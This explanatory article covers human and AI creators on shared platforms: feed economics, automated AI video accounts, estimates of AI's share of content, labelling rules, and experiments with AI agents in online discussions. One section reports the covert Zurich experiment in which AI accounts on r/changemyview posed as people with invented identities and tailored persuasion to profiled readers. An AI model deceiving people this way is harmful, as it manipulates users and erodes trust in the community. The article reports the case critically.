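# Human and AI creators on the same platforms: disclosure, audience trust and creators' livelihoods

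## What is a mixed community of human and AI creators?

A mixed community is a platform or group in which human creators and AI creators publish to the same audience. As of December 2026, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Spotify are all mixed communities. AI creators depend on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from a short written request. Some are invented people with a name and a face, while others are accounts that produce hundreds of clips with little human involvement.

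In a mixed community, human and AI creators post on the same platform and compete for viewers' limited time. Someone on Instagram might watch business advice from Konstantinos Synodinos, a real person, then a face cream recommendation from a young woman whose face and voice were generated by a small company, then a melodrama about cats from an account that posts dozens of AI-made clips a day. This sequence is imaginary, but it resembles real cases. Synodinos appears in Digiday's *The state of generative AI in the creator economy* (2026). *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes AI influencers who endorse brands alongside human ones on Instagram. It opens with a one-minute AI-generated story, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white one.

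### How a feed chooses and pays

A creator posts by uploading a file and a caption. This is free on the big video and photo platforms.

Older social networks mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed. TikTok's main feed, and the short-video feeds that Instagram and YouTube built in response, also show many posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A recommendation system estimates which posts each viewer is most likely to watch, like or share, and puts those first. An account with no followers can therefore reach millions of people if its early viewers respond well.

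Those responses (views, likes, comments, shares and bookmarks) are called engagement. Platforms use them to measure how a post did and to decide what to recommend next. As Li and Banks point out, a viewer who likes or shares an AI clip gives the system reason to recommend more of them to that viewer. A sarcastic comment may well have the same effect. Platforms offer a "Not interested" button, but earlier research cited by Li and Banks suggests that it often seems not to work. Coordinated bots can also inflate engagement numbers. This process works the same way regardless of who or what made the post. Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, has said that the platform treats "slop" (a common insult for low-effort, mass-produced AI material) the same as human work.

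Finally, creators earn money in several ways. A platform may share advertising income or pay rewards for popular posts. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, for instance, had a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days as of August 2026, according to Li and Banks. Brands pay creators to recommend products, and fans buy things from them directly. Music services mostly use a royalty pool, a fixed sum divided by share of total plays. If the pool is $1 million and human musicians' tracks are played 100 million times, each play earns one cent. If AI tracks then add 25 million plays and the pool stays the same size, each play earns 0.8 cents. The human musicians together receive $800,000 instead of $1 million, even though people play their tracks as often as before.

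AI creators matter in such a system mostly because making one more post costs them so little. Suppose that one clip in a thousand becomes a hit and earns its maker $2,000. The average clip is then worth $2. Someone who spends a day on each clip can't live on that and has to make clips with much better odds. An account that spends 20 cents on each clip makes an average profit of $1.80 per clip, and does best by posting as many as the platform allows. If each clip has the same independent chance *p* of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit in *n* clips is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, ten clips give a 1% chance and a thousand clips give 63%.

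The figures are made up, and copies of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, so real clips are not independent draws. A platform can also cut off an account that floods it. But the calculation leaves out a second benefit of posting in quantity. Every post is a low-effort test of what the ranking system rewards, and the operator can copy whatever worked. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) describes TikTok accounts that work this way, 354 of which drew 4.5 billion views in a month.

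Human creators face the same incentives. Li and Banks note that people who despise this material in their own feeds may still want to make it if it pays, and that someone who lives off visibility may not be able to afford to refuse. Platforms also have a stake in it. YouTube has built Google's video generator Veo 3 into Shorts, its short-video service, so the same company supplies the tool, ranks the resulting videos and pays for the views.

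### Kinds of AI creator

The mildest case is AI-assisted work, where a person uses AI for part of the job. Digiday cites a report from Wondercraft, a company that sells AI production tools, in which 80 percent of creators used AI somewhere in their workflow. A less typical example is Synodinos, who uses a program called ECHO ME to write chat messages to his followers in his own style. He says he can now hold thousands of Instagram conversations at once. The entry price is $50 a month for about 500 AI responses and inbox monitoring.

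An AI persona is an account presented as a character with an AI-generated face, voice or writing. A person or company usually runs it. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) lists fake veterans, faith healers and Viking rockers, all characters of this type, among the AI material on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Some brands are curious about personas because a generated spokesperson won't go off script and say something offensive, but Kseniia Petrina, who runs an influencer marketing company, told Digiday that she had seen no real proof that personas outperform people.

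An AI persona can also be based on a living person. In January 2026 the TikTok star Khaby Lame signed over the rights to his AI "twin" to a Hong Kong printing firm, in a deal reportedly worth $975 million. The firm's shares have since fallen by 90%. When a persona isn't based on a real person, its ownership is unclear. A real influencer can often invoke a right of publicity against someone who copies her face, but Victoria Schwartz, a law professor at Pepperdine, says that no court has yet dealt with a face that doesn't belong to a real person.

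An automated AI account mass-produces AI posts with little human work. It may or may not feature a recurring character. AI Forensics, a group that investigates how platforms' algorithms behave, calls these accounts "Agentic AI Accounts", and the TikTok accounts in its study are the clearest example. The word "agentic" is a little misleading, because a program that makes fifty cat videos a day to a fixed recipe and posts them on schedule doesn't choose anything.

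The term "AI agent" is better reserved for a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as posting, replying or following. ECHO ME comes close to this when it does more than draft replies. According to Digiday, it can track the likes and comments on a creator's posts, rank followers by how likely they are to buy, and send offers to the most likely buyers. The creator sets it up but doesn't make the individual decisions. Moltbook, a forum that opened in early 2026 for agents to post and reply to one another, takes the idea much further.

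Finally, a platform can run the characters itself. Meta (2023) launched AI characters with their own Facebook and Instagram profiles, and managed the profiles and their pictures. Well-known people lent their faces to some of them. There were 28 characters, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*. They included Carter, a dating coach, and Liv, whom Meta presented as a Black, queer mother of two. Few people paid attention until around the start of 2025, when the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about her makers. The chatbot replied that none of them were Black, though a chatbot's answer is poor evidence about who worked on it. Meta took the remaining profiles down within days, but had not clearly given up on the idea. Li and Banks quote Connor Hayes, then a Meta vice president, as expecting AI accounts to exist on its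 platforms much as human accounts do.

These categories overlap, and imprecise figures make them harder to tell apart. Shahrzad Rafati, whose company RHEI sells AI agents to creators, told Digiday that within about a year 90 percent of content would be AI-generated or AI-assisted. That figure groups a novelist who checks her spelling with AI with an operation that mass-produces AI cat videos, so even if the forecast came true, it would be little help in estimating how many of the creators in a feed were people.

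### Platforms for AI video alone

A few companies have tried giving AI work its own platform. The best-known attempt was the Sora app, a feed of short AI-generated videos that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched in September 2025 and has since closed. OpenAI wanted the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that TikTok and Instagram attract, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

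I think the closure is only weak evidence against AI-only feeds. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power during an industry-wide shortage, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. Axios also describes the app as only briefly popular, so fading interest may have contributed.

Vibes, Meta's rival to OpenAI's Sora, is still running. It began in September 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app, and by February 2026 Meta was testing a separate app for it, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). Meta updated its instructions for both apps in late November 2026, though neither is available everywhere. Vibes is an AI-only platform because Meta accepts only AI-generated videos there, and a user with a still picture has to animate it first.

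On an "AI-only" platform, the videos are AI-generated, but people still post them. The posts on Vibes come from both "people and AI profiles", in Meta's words, and a user can rework someone else's clip by changing the prompt, the music or the faces in it. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) invited users to cross-post their clips to Instagram and Facebook, where the clips compete with everyone else's. Sora's clips spread to other social media in the same way while the app was running. AI-only platforms therefore do little to keep AI work out of mixed feeds, and may well be a source of it.

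### Three meanings of "authentic"

People who argue about AI creators often use "authentic" to mean three different things: that a real person is behind the account, that somebody made the work by hand, or that what the work shows is true.

An account presents a real person if that person exists and stands behind what it posts. Human involvement alone isn't enough, because a human set up nearly every AI persona too. Petrina refers to such a person when she tells Digiday that creator marketing depends on the audience's belief in "a real person making a real judgement". Handwork is a matter of degree, since most videos went through software of some kind long before generative AI. Neither a real person nor handwork determines whether a post is true. For example, a real woman can film herself without any AI and recommend a supplement with false claims that it works.

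Suppose a follower asks Synodinos which accounting program he uses, and ECHO ME sends back the right answer in his voice. Synodinos is a real person who chose to have the software answer for him, and the answer is true, but he didn't write it and may never see it. Whether the follower has a complaint depends on what she thought she was getting, and Digiday found it unclear whether his followers know that software is replying. Synodinos says the tool came to feel "like an extension of myself".

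The distinction also matters for rules, because a rule written for one meaning can miss the others. Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label, which Social Media Today describes as a way to keep users from mistaking AI characters for people, concerns the person. Meta's requirement to label realistic AI media is closer to the question of truth. Dupré notes that it leaves out obviously unreal material, such as animated soap operas about fruit, no matter how little handwork went into it. Neither rule would cover a plain text message from ECHO ME.

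### Labels, detection and demotion

An AI label is a notice to viewers that AI made or altered a post or account. A label or statement added by the creator is a self-disclosure. Platforms also add labels on their own. Either the creator or Instagram can add Instagram's "AI info" label, according to WERSM's *Instagram Adds AI Creator Labels to Boost Transparency*.

To label a post without the creator's help, a platform needs evidence that AI was involved, which can come from provenance metadata, a watermark or an AI detector. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records how it was made, including the tools used. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA, but the record can be lost when somebody takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format. A watermark is a signal in the picture, sound or text itself. It may be visible,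 like the mark Meta put in the lower left corner of its AI characters' pictures in 2023, or hidden so that only software can find it. An AI detector is a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. It works without cooperation from the toolmaker or the creator, but it can miss AI-made work or flag human work as AI-made.

Demotion is a platform's decision to recommend a post or account less, or not at all, without removing it. Since 2 December 2026, Meta has demoted realistic AI media that lack a label, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The creator gets a notice and can regain eligibility for recommendation by disclosing the AI use or asking for a review, according to Dupré. Anyone with the link can still watch the post, but an account that depends on strangers' views loses most of its audience and the income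 that audience brought in.

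## How do automated AI accounts work, and how much do they publish?

The operator of an automated AI account picks a format that already draws views, generates many variants, posts them, and then makes more of whichever get the most engagement. The cycle is short and software can handle most of it, so one person can run several accounts.

### The production cycle

In an AI Forensics study of TikTok accounts, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) found mostly themes that drew attention long before generative AI: cute animals, disasters, sexualised women and hostility to immigrants. About two thirds of the accounts kept to one theme and posted slight variations on it. Another 19% moved from trend to trend.

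Operators who lack ideas can buy ready-made prompts, the written requests that a video model turns into a clip. Yapper.so, a website whose landing page reads "Make Viral AI content", offers a catalogue of them alongside video models. Some entries show how many views and likes an earlier clip got and link to the live post. Tested prompts save time, and they also save money because many video tools charge even for failed attempts. The researchers came across the site through realscarytok, a TikTok account with more than half a million followers that posted fake news footage and advertised Yapper.so in its profile.

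Generating the variants is cheap by the standards of video production. In late 2025, Google's Veo 3 cost about 40 cents per second of video, and one of Alibaba's faster models cost 8 cents. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the clips in their data cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to make, or roughly 80 cents to $2.50 each. Many tools return several versions of the same prompt, so the operator can post the best one or all of them.

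The operator then posts the clips and waits for one to become popular. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, told Michigan Public (2025) that the point is to win "the algorithmic lottery". Unlike a lottery player, though, the operator can learn from the clips that fail.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an operator has ten formats and can spend $1,000 on clips that cost $1 each. Nine formats average one hit per 1,000 clips and the tenth averages one per 50, but she doesn't know which is the strong one. Each hit earns $200. If she makes 100 clips in each format, she can expect 0.9 hits from the nine weak formats together and 2 from the strong one, for $580 in revenue and a $420 loss. If she instead makes 30 in each, identifies the strong format and makes the remaining 700 clips in it, she can expect about 15 hits and a profit of nearly $2,000. Someone who only has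 time to make ten clips by hand can try each format once, and will learn almost nothing about which is strongest.

Real testing is harder than this. Thirty clips in the strong format have only a 45% chance of including a hit, so the operator has to rely on weaker signals, such as how the ordinary clips performed. Other accounts will also copy a format that works, which probably makes it less effective.

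Not every operator would accept this description, although the cycle works the same way whether or not the operator enjoys it. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who runs a channel of AI-made kitten clips, told Michigan Public that making them is creative and fun.

### What 354 TikTok accounts did in a month

To find accounts to monitor, Stanusch and colleagues opened a new TikTok account in Italy and played a few dozen AI clips on it. They then scrolled through TikTok's main feed, For You, watching to the end any clip that looked AI-made and skipping everything else within five seconds. After three two-hour sessions in July and early August 2025, they exported the viewing history and removed the accounts that didn't post AI material. This left 383 accounts, and they visited 354 of them every day from 13 August to 13 September.

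TikTok recommended these accounts to a viewer in Italy who seemed very interested in AI video, so they are not a random sample. About a fifth of them had Italian as their language. The study could not include accounts whose clips TikTok shows to nobody, and there may be a great many of those, so the typical automated account is probably less successful than the ones described here. The feed also offered more of whatever the researchers had just watched, and they think this inflated the number of accounts devoted to women's bodies.

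The accounts' 4.5 billion views came from 43,798 posts. Only 9,898 of those posts were published during the study's one-month period, according to its detailed results, though its summary gives the impression that both totals cover just that month. The view count is almost certainly a running total too, because the ten most-viewed accounts together drew about 346 million views during the month, and the tenth drew only 14 million.

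Output varied widely among the 354 accounts. Over the month, 123 posted nothing and only 11 posted more than 100 clips. The busiest, veritaswebb, which makes fake news reports, posted 374, or about 12 a day. One account posted 70 times in a single day.

Among the active accounts, the number of new posts correlated only weakly with views (0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). None of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. An account called ia.liga.de.izan posted 187 clips of fantasy scenes and women, which averaged 1,289 views, and only one passed 10,000. The account lucyvision0, which posted sports and animal clips among other things, drew 98 million views without being among the busiest. This fits the example above, in which posting a lot helps only once the operator has found a format that works. The same pattern would also appear if a few lucky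 clips brought in most of the views, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Around 65% of the accounts dated from early 2025. Some of this surely reflects rapid growth, since good video models had only just become available. But these accounts also disappear quickly, so most of those online at any moment will be young even if the total isn't growing. By 13 November, 68 of the original 383 were no longer accessible because TikTok or their owners had removed them. Some also come back. An account that specialised in explosions and disasters vanished during the study, and what looked like the same one reappeared under a new name.

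### How the accounts earn

Only 13% of the posts qualified for TikTok's own payments. The Creator Rewards Program required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days. 129 of the accounts had enough followers, and 89 of those also had enough views. However, the programme pays only for videos at least a minute long, and most AI clips last five to eight seconds because that is what the models produce in one go.

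Some operators stretch their material to reach one minute. In one video, children fall into a hole, disappear under cement and are rescued by a cat. The story takes 35 seconds, and the video then repeats it in a slightly different rendering, apparently because the operator ran the prompt twice and used both results.

Others look for money elsewhere. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 accounts whose profiles advertised AI tools or courses in making viral videos, and 12 that posted advertisements or sponsored material. Several posed as influencers, each with a recurring character who recommended products in the first person. Two accounts sold their own merchandise, and two more lost much of their audience when they moved into health supplements. These numbers are small for a group of 383 accounts, which suggests that many had no visible income at the time.

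The accounts' earnings are unknown, because the researchers could see posts and profiles but not payments. Yapper.so displays reviews from customers who say their income has gone up, but those are advertisements, and at least two of the reviewers also promoted Yapper.so on their own profiles. The tools' sellers get paid whether or not people watch the clips.

The strongest evidence that a few operators do very well comes from YouTube. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, looked at 15,000 trending channels and found 278 that posted only low-grade AI material. According to Search Engine Journal, those channels had 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million a year in advertising revenue as of October 2025, or about $420,000 per channel. The revenue figures are outside estimates, though, and Kapwing started from lists of channels that were already trending, which probably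 earn more than most AI channels.

### How much of each platform is AI-made?

The largest figures cover everything models generate, posted or not. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) put the number of AI videos generated in 2026 at 6.2 to 9.5 billion. They measured the output of two services and added counts disclosed by six other providers. One service, Grok Imagine, accounts for about three fifths of the lower figure. Many of these clips never reach a feed because their makers discard them or keep them private.

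AI's share of the music on Deezer, a French streaming service, depends heavily on whether one counts uploads or streams. Deezer runs its own AI detector on the tracks that distributors send it. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for the company, reported that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, which on peak days was more than half of all new music. In January the figure was 60,000 a day, or 39%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams.

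A third Deezer figure seems to contradict that one, but it measures how widely AI music has spread and is a poor measure of how much of it people hear. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A listener with one AI track among 2,000 songs counts as much towards the 57% as a listener who plays nothing else.

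AI's share of plays can be much smaller than its share of uploads. If AI makes up a share *u* of a batch of uploads, and the average AI item gets *r* times as many plays as the average human one, then AI's share of the batch's plays is *ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*). For example, if half the uploads are AI-made and each gets a fortieth as many plays as a human track, AI's share of the plays is 2.4%. Its share of all plays on a music service will be lower still, because people also listen to decades of older songs.

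AI tracks have a low share of streams on Deezer partly because it keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations, so their share could be higher on a service that doesn't. Deezer also judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, which typically means someone is inflating play counts to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is around 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, although its upload figure would be too low if the detector misses tracks.

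*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 TikTok search results for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, collected in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. People fluent in the local languages checked the posts by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and automated accounts had posted over 80% of it. The top Instagram results included only 13 such posts.

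The 25% is a share of search results, so it depends on the topics searched and on how TikTok ranks videos. The AI share of all TikTok uploads might be higher or lower. The researchers chose search because it depends less than the feed does on what a viewer has watched before. This makes countries and topics easier to compare, but search results are less representative of what people mostly see.

The newest hand count, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), gathered 10,722 posts from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them closely. It judged 177, or 35%, to be generated or manipulated. Two features of the study push that figure up. It counts convincing fakes made with older techniques, including video game footage, and five of its 20 search terms were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". If those five terms supplied a quarter of the 500 posts and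 all of those posts were AI-made, then 52 of the other 375, or 14%, would be generated or manipulated. The true figure for the ordinary terms, which were mostly about politics and public safety, is probably between 14% and 35%.

TikTok's own count was 1.3 billion posts with an AI label as of November 2025. TikTok didn't give a total number of posts, so the share with a label is unknown. The count also leaves out AI posts without a label, which made up more than half of the AI posts in the account study.

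The best-known figure for AI-generated video on YouTube comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Kapwing opened a new account and classified the first 500 Shorts that appeared, of which 104, or 21%, were AI-generated. The Decoder notes that none of the first 16 were, and that the proportion then climbed steadily. Only Google can say whether this was because YouTube's system favours such clips or because people upload so many of them. Kapwing used one account in one session, so another new user might see quite a different mix, and regular users' feeds depend on what they watch. The data are also more than a year old.

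Kapwing's two measures gave very different results. The 278 channels that posted only AI slop made up less than 2% of the trending channels it examined, while AI clips filled a fifth of the new account's feed. The feed count includes AI clips from channels that also post other videos, but the channel count leaves those channels out. A small number of channels can also fill a large part of a feed if they post constantly and the system recommends them.

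On LinkedIn, the professional network, the AI work is mostly text, and the counting falls to software. Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, used posts that volunteers with its browser extension scrolled past between April and June 2026. 404 Media points out the advantage of this method, which is that it measures what people actually come across and ignores posts that nobody sees. The Decoder gives the share of posts that Pangram's detector judged to be fully AI-generated:

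| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector in their browser are unlikely to be typical readers, and nobody knows which way that skews the results. The share of LinkedIn posts written by AI clearly varies with length, though, and 40% is the figure for long posts only.

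A second estimate for LinkedIn is lower. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, scored 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026, with an open detector that Pangram had helped to develop. It put 23% of them in its most AI-like class. The researchers also ran it on posts from 2012 to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it put 6.6% of those in the same class, nearly all of which must be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate for human posts is the same today and the detector misses no AI posts, the true share is about 18%. Any missed AI posts would make the true share higher.

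The two studies differ in period, detector and sample, so the gap between them doesn't prove that LinkedIn's feed favours AI posts. LinkedIn does seem to have more AI writing than the web at large, though. Fortune (2026) reports a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 web pages from July 2026, in which 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship.

Most of the LinkedIn authors in Wu and colleagues' data look like people who have a model write or polish an occasional post, rather than automated accounts. The 20% who relied most on AI averaged 5.3 posts over nine months, compared with 3.9 for the 20% who relied on it least. An automated TikTok account can publish that many in a morning. Authors whose use of AI rose posted about 11% more often afterwards, but those whose use fell also posted 4.5% more often, so the link between AI use and posting frequency is weak.

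Automation on LinkedIn is more visible in the comments. The company told Fortune (2026) in July that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. That figure covers only the attempts it caught, so it doesn't show how many of the comments under a post came from software.

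## What happens when AI agents join the conversation?

Most of the accounts described so far only post. AI that replies affects people more directly, because someone who gets an answer will usually assume the sender has read what they wrote. Most of the evidence on such replies comes from experiments lasting between half an hour and four days, with small groups on purpose-built sites. There is much less evidence from ordinary communities.

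### Participation and quality

Many online comments get no reply, and AI agents can easily change that. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students at a US university discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads contained only people. In the other six, an AI agent got a turn after every two human comments, so about a third of the comments came from AI. The agents had ordinary display names and no AI label. In the human-only threads, 63% of the students who posted got no reply. That share fell to 27% with generic agents and to 21% with agents that had a persona, meaning an age, a gender and a writing style modelled on real Reddit users.

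The students didn't post much more, though. They averaged 2.0 comments each without AI, 2.0 with generic agents and 2.2 with persona agents, and the share who posted a second time was 56%, 55% and 58%. Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that nobody in the human-only threads got one that fast. But if fast replies had kept many people in the discussion, a larger share of students in the AI threads should have posted twice. Posting again may also have caused some of the fast replies. Every second human comment gave an agent a turn, so a student who posted twice in quick succession could trigger a reply herself.

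The generic agents made people feel more heard (5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 without AI), while the persona agents made no difference. This may be because the generic agents asked more questions, while the persona agents mostly talked about themselves. When one student recalled a dog eating the family's Thanksgiving dinner, a generic agent asked whether there was anything left to salvage, and the student came back to continue the story. However, students in the generic threads replied to one another less (0.35 replies each, against 0.48 without AI). With only three threads of each kind, differences of this size could be chance.

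AI can also enter a conversation by helping people write their own comments. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 US participants into chat rooms of five. Each group discussed cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A chat assistant answered questions in a sidebar, a conversation starter proposed ways to respond to a comment, and a feedback tool suggested improvements to drafts. The fourth tool wrote an agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing reply for the participant to choose from.

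All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. The conversation starter spread comments more evenly among the five people, and it was the only tool that clearly improved a comment's chance of getting a reply. Participants who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies said AI would make them more likely to join online discussions.

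Readers were less pleased, and every tool increased "dislike" reactions. Participants rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starter. They also rated the replies they received lower, except in the groups with ready-made replies, where ratings were slightly higher. Many described the AI-assisted text as generic or robotic.

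These results fit together if a writing tool helps the writer, who may be lost for words, but gives the other four people in the discussion a longer, blander comment to read. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because only 13 to 16% of comments in the chat-assistant groups shared text with the assistant's answers. Møller and colleagues also report that conversations got worse after AI entered a thread, even among people who weren't using it.

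The tools also made people suspicious of one another. Participants thought that 13.8% of the others were using AI when nobody had a tool, and between 37.7% and 43.6% when they had one. Anyone with a tool could guess that the others had one too, so the increase doesn't show that participants could recognise AI writing. Among the Thanksgiving students, 61% of those in human-only threads believed that someone in the thread was an AI, almost the same as in the threads with agents. All of the students had read a consent form saying that AI agents might take part, which seems to have been enough to make most of them suspect someone.

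### Does AI make everyone's contributions alike?

AI comments resemble one another more than human comments do. Chakraborty and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.2 continue 120 real Reddit threads. They then used software to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, and averaged the similarity between all pairs of comments in a thread. The similarity was 0.23 for the human threads, 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for persona agents.

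In the Thanksgiving threads, the students' own comments were more varied when AI agents took part. The similarity between the students' comments was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it. Students in the human-only threads kept returning to football and to Thanksgiving meals with friends, while those in the AI threads also talked about films, games and other holidays. A question from an agent may be enough to move people beyond the obvious subject.

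*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, reports a similar result from a longer chain of contributions. The researchers arranged participants in five-by-five grids. Everyone started from the same short story, in which John can't find his front-door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside. In each round, a new participant at each place in the grid chose one of the neighbours' stories from the previous round and elaborated on it. Each grid produced 625 stories over 25 rounds. One grid contained only people, another only GPT-4o, and the third a mixture. Nobody knew that some of the stories came from AI.

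Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by how little the stories overlapped in their wording. The AI-only grid began with the most diverse stories but lost some of that diversity as they converged on cosmic themes, with words like "celestial" and "dreams". People stayed close to the original, and John, the cat and the keys still appeared at the end of the human-only grid. The mixed grid began with about as little diversity as the human-only one, but gained the most and ended as the most diverse. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o added new material while people kept enough of the old to continue separate storylines.

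The more diverse stories weren't necessarily better. On a five-point scale of creativity, outside raters gave the mixed grid's stories an average of 2.33, the human-only stories 2.48 and the AI-only stories 3.57, although the mixed grid improved over time. The study also seems to have run only one grid of each kind, so a repeat might turn out differently. The mixed grid was probably about 41% human, based on the paper's totals of 254 people and 371 AI contributions, rather than the even split the paper describes.

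In both experiments, people and AI together produced more variety than people alone. Neither experiment resembles a community whose members know each other and return for years, and participants in the story grids contributed only once.

### The secret accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known case of AI replies in a real community is an experiment conducted without the members' knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users at the time, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

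*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For each post, software generated sixteen candidate replies, a language model compared them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. For the personalised replies, another model used the past posts of the person who had started the discussion to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

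Many of the accounts invented a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that, of the 1,532 comments the forum's moderators later released, 43% claimed some personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

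The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces statements from both sides. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the question was important and that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They said they had checked each comment for harm but had not written any themselves.

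The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university refused at first, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important, but it formally warned the lead researcher. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then said they regretted the discomfort they had caused. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Retraction Watch later learned that they had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee.

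Trust was a theme in the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members stopped believing they were talking to people. The experiment also had defenders, including a Retraction Watch reader who asked why it mattered who had written the words when everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym.

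That objection holds for comments that only make an argument, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, but it doesn't hold for comments that cite invented experiences. When a commenter says she saw something at a shelter, readers treat this as evidence, and here the evidence was made up. People using pseudonyms can lie too, but a person working without AI can't easily keep up dozens of identities and tailor each reply to a profile of its reader.

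### What the case shows about consent

The researchers were right that labelling each comment as AI would have prevented them from measuring how people respond to comments they take for human. But people can agree to join an experiment without learning which partners are AI. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent, then chatted without knowing whether the other side was a person or an AI. Those in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) agreed in advance to possible exposure to persuasive material.

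A community can also give permission as a group. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers asked the moderators of 58 Reddit forums for permission to test a chatbot on people who post toxic comments. Seven forums agreed, and the researchers then recruited 893 participants. The r/changemyview moderators say they gladly help researchers who ask first, and they objected both to not being asked and to the manipulation of members.

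Asking for permission can distort a study's results, because volunteers may differ from ordinary members and a warning about AI changes how people see the conversation, as the suspicious Thanksgiving students show. Most communities will also decline or ignore the request, if the 7 out of 58 that agreed are typical. The r/changemyview moderators would very likely have refused to host AI accounts posing as rape survivors. But expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask, because it means the researchers had grounds to think the community would object.

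The University of Zurich's ethics committee seems to have accepted much of this. It told Retraction Watch that it intended to adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

### Declared and hidden helpers

Fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters, depends heavily on readers and writers responding to each other. Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues surveyed fan fiction readers and writers in mid-2024 for *Online Storytelling Spaces*. Of the 489 responses, 332 appeared to come from bots, which left 157 from people.

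Of those 157, 86% thought authors should disclose AI involvement, and 58% said they would feel deceived if they found out afterwards that AI had written a story they had read. They were more relaxed about visible tools that help with grammar or ideas. These tools leave the writer in charge, and because their use is open, readers can decide whether to spend time on the story. About three quarters also regarded reading and writing fan fiction as social activities, and one reader valued knowing "that someone feels the same about a character". Someone who leaves a long comment under a story is writing to its author, and if software wrote the story on its own, there is no author to appreciate the comment.

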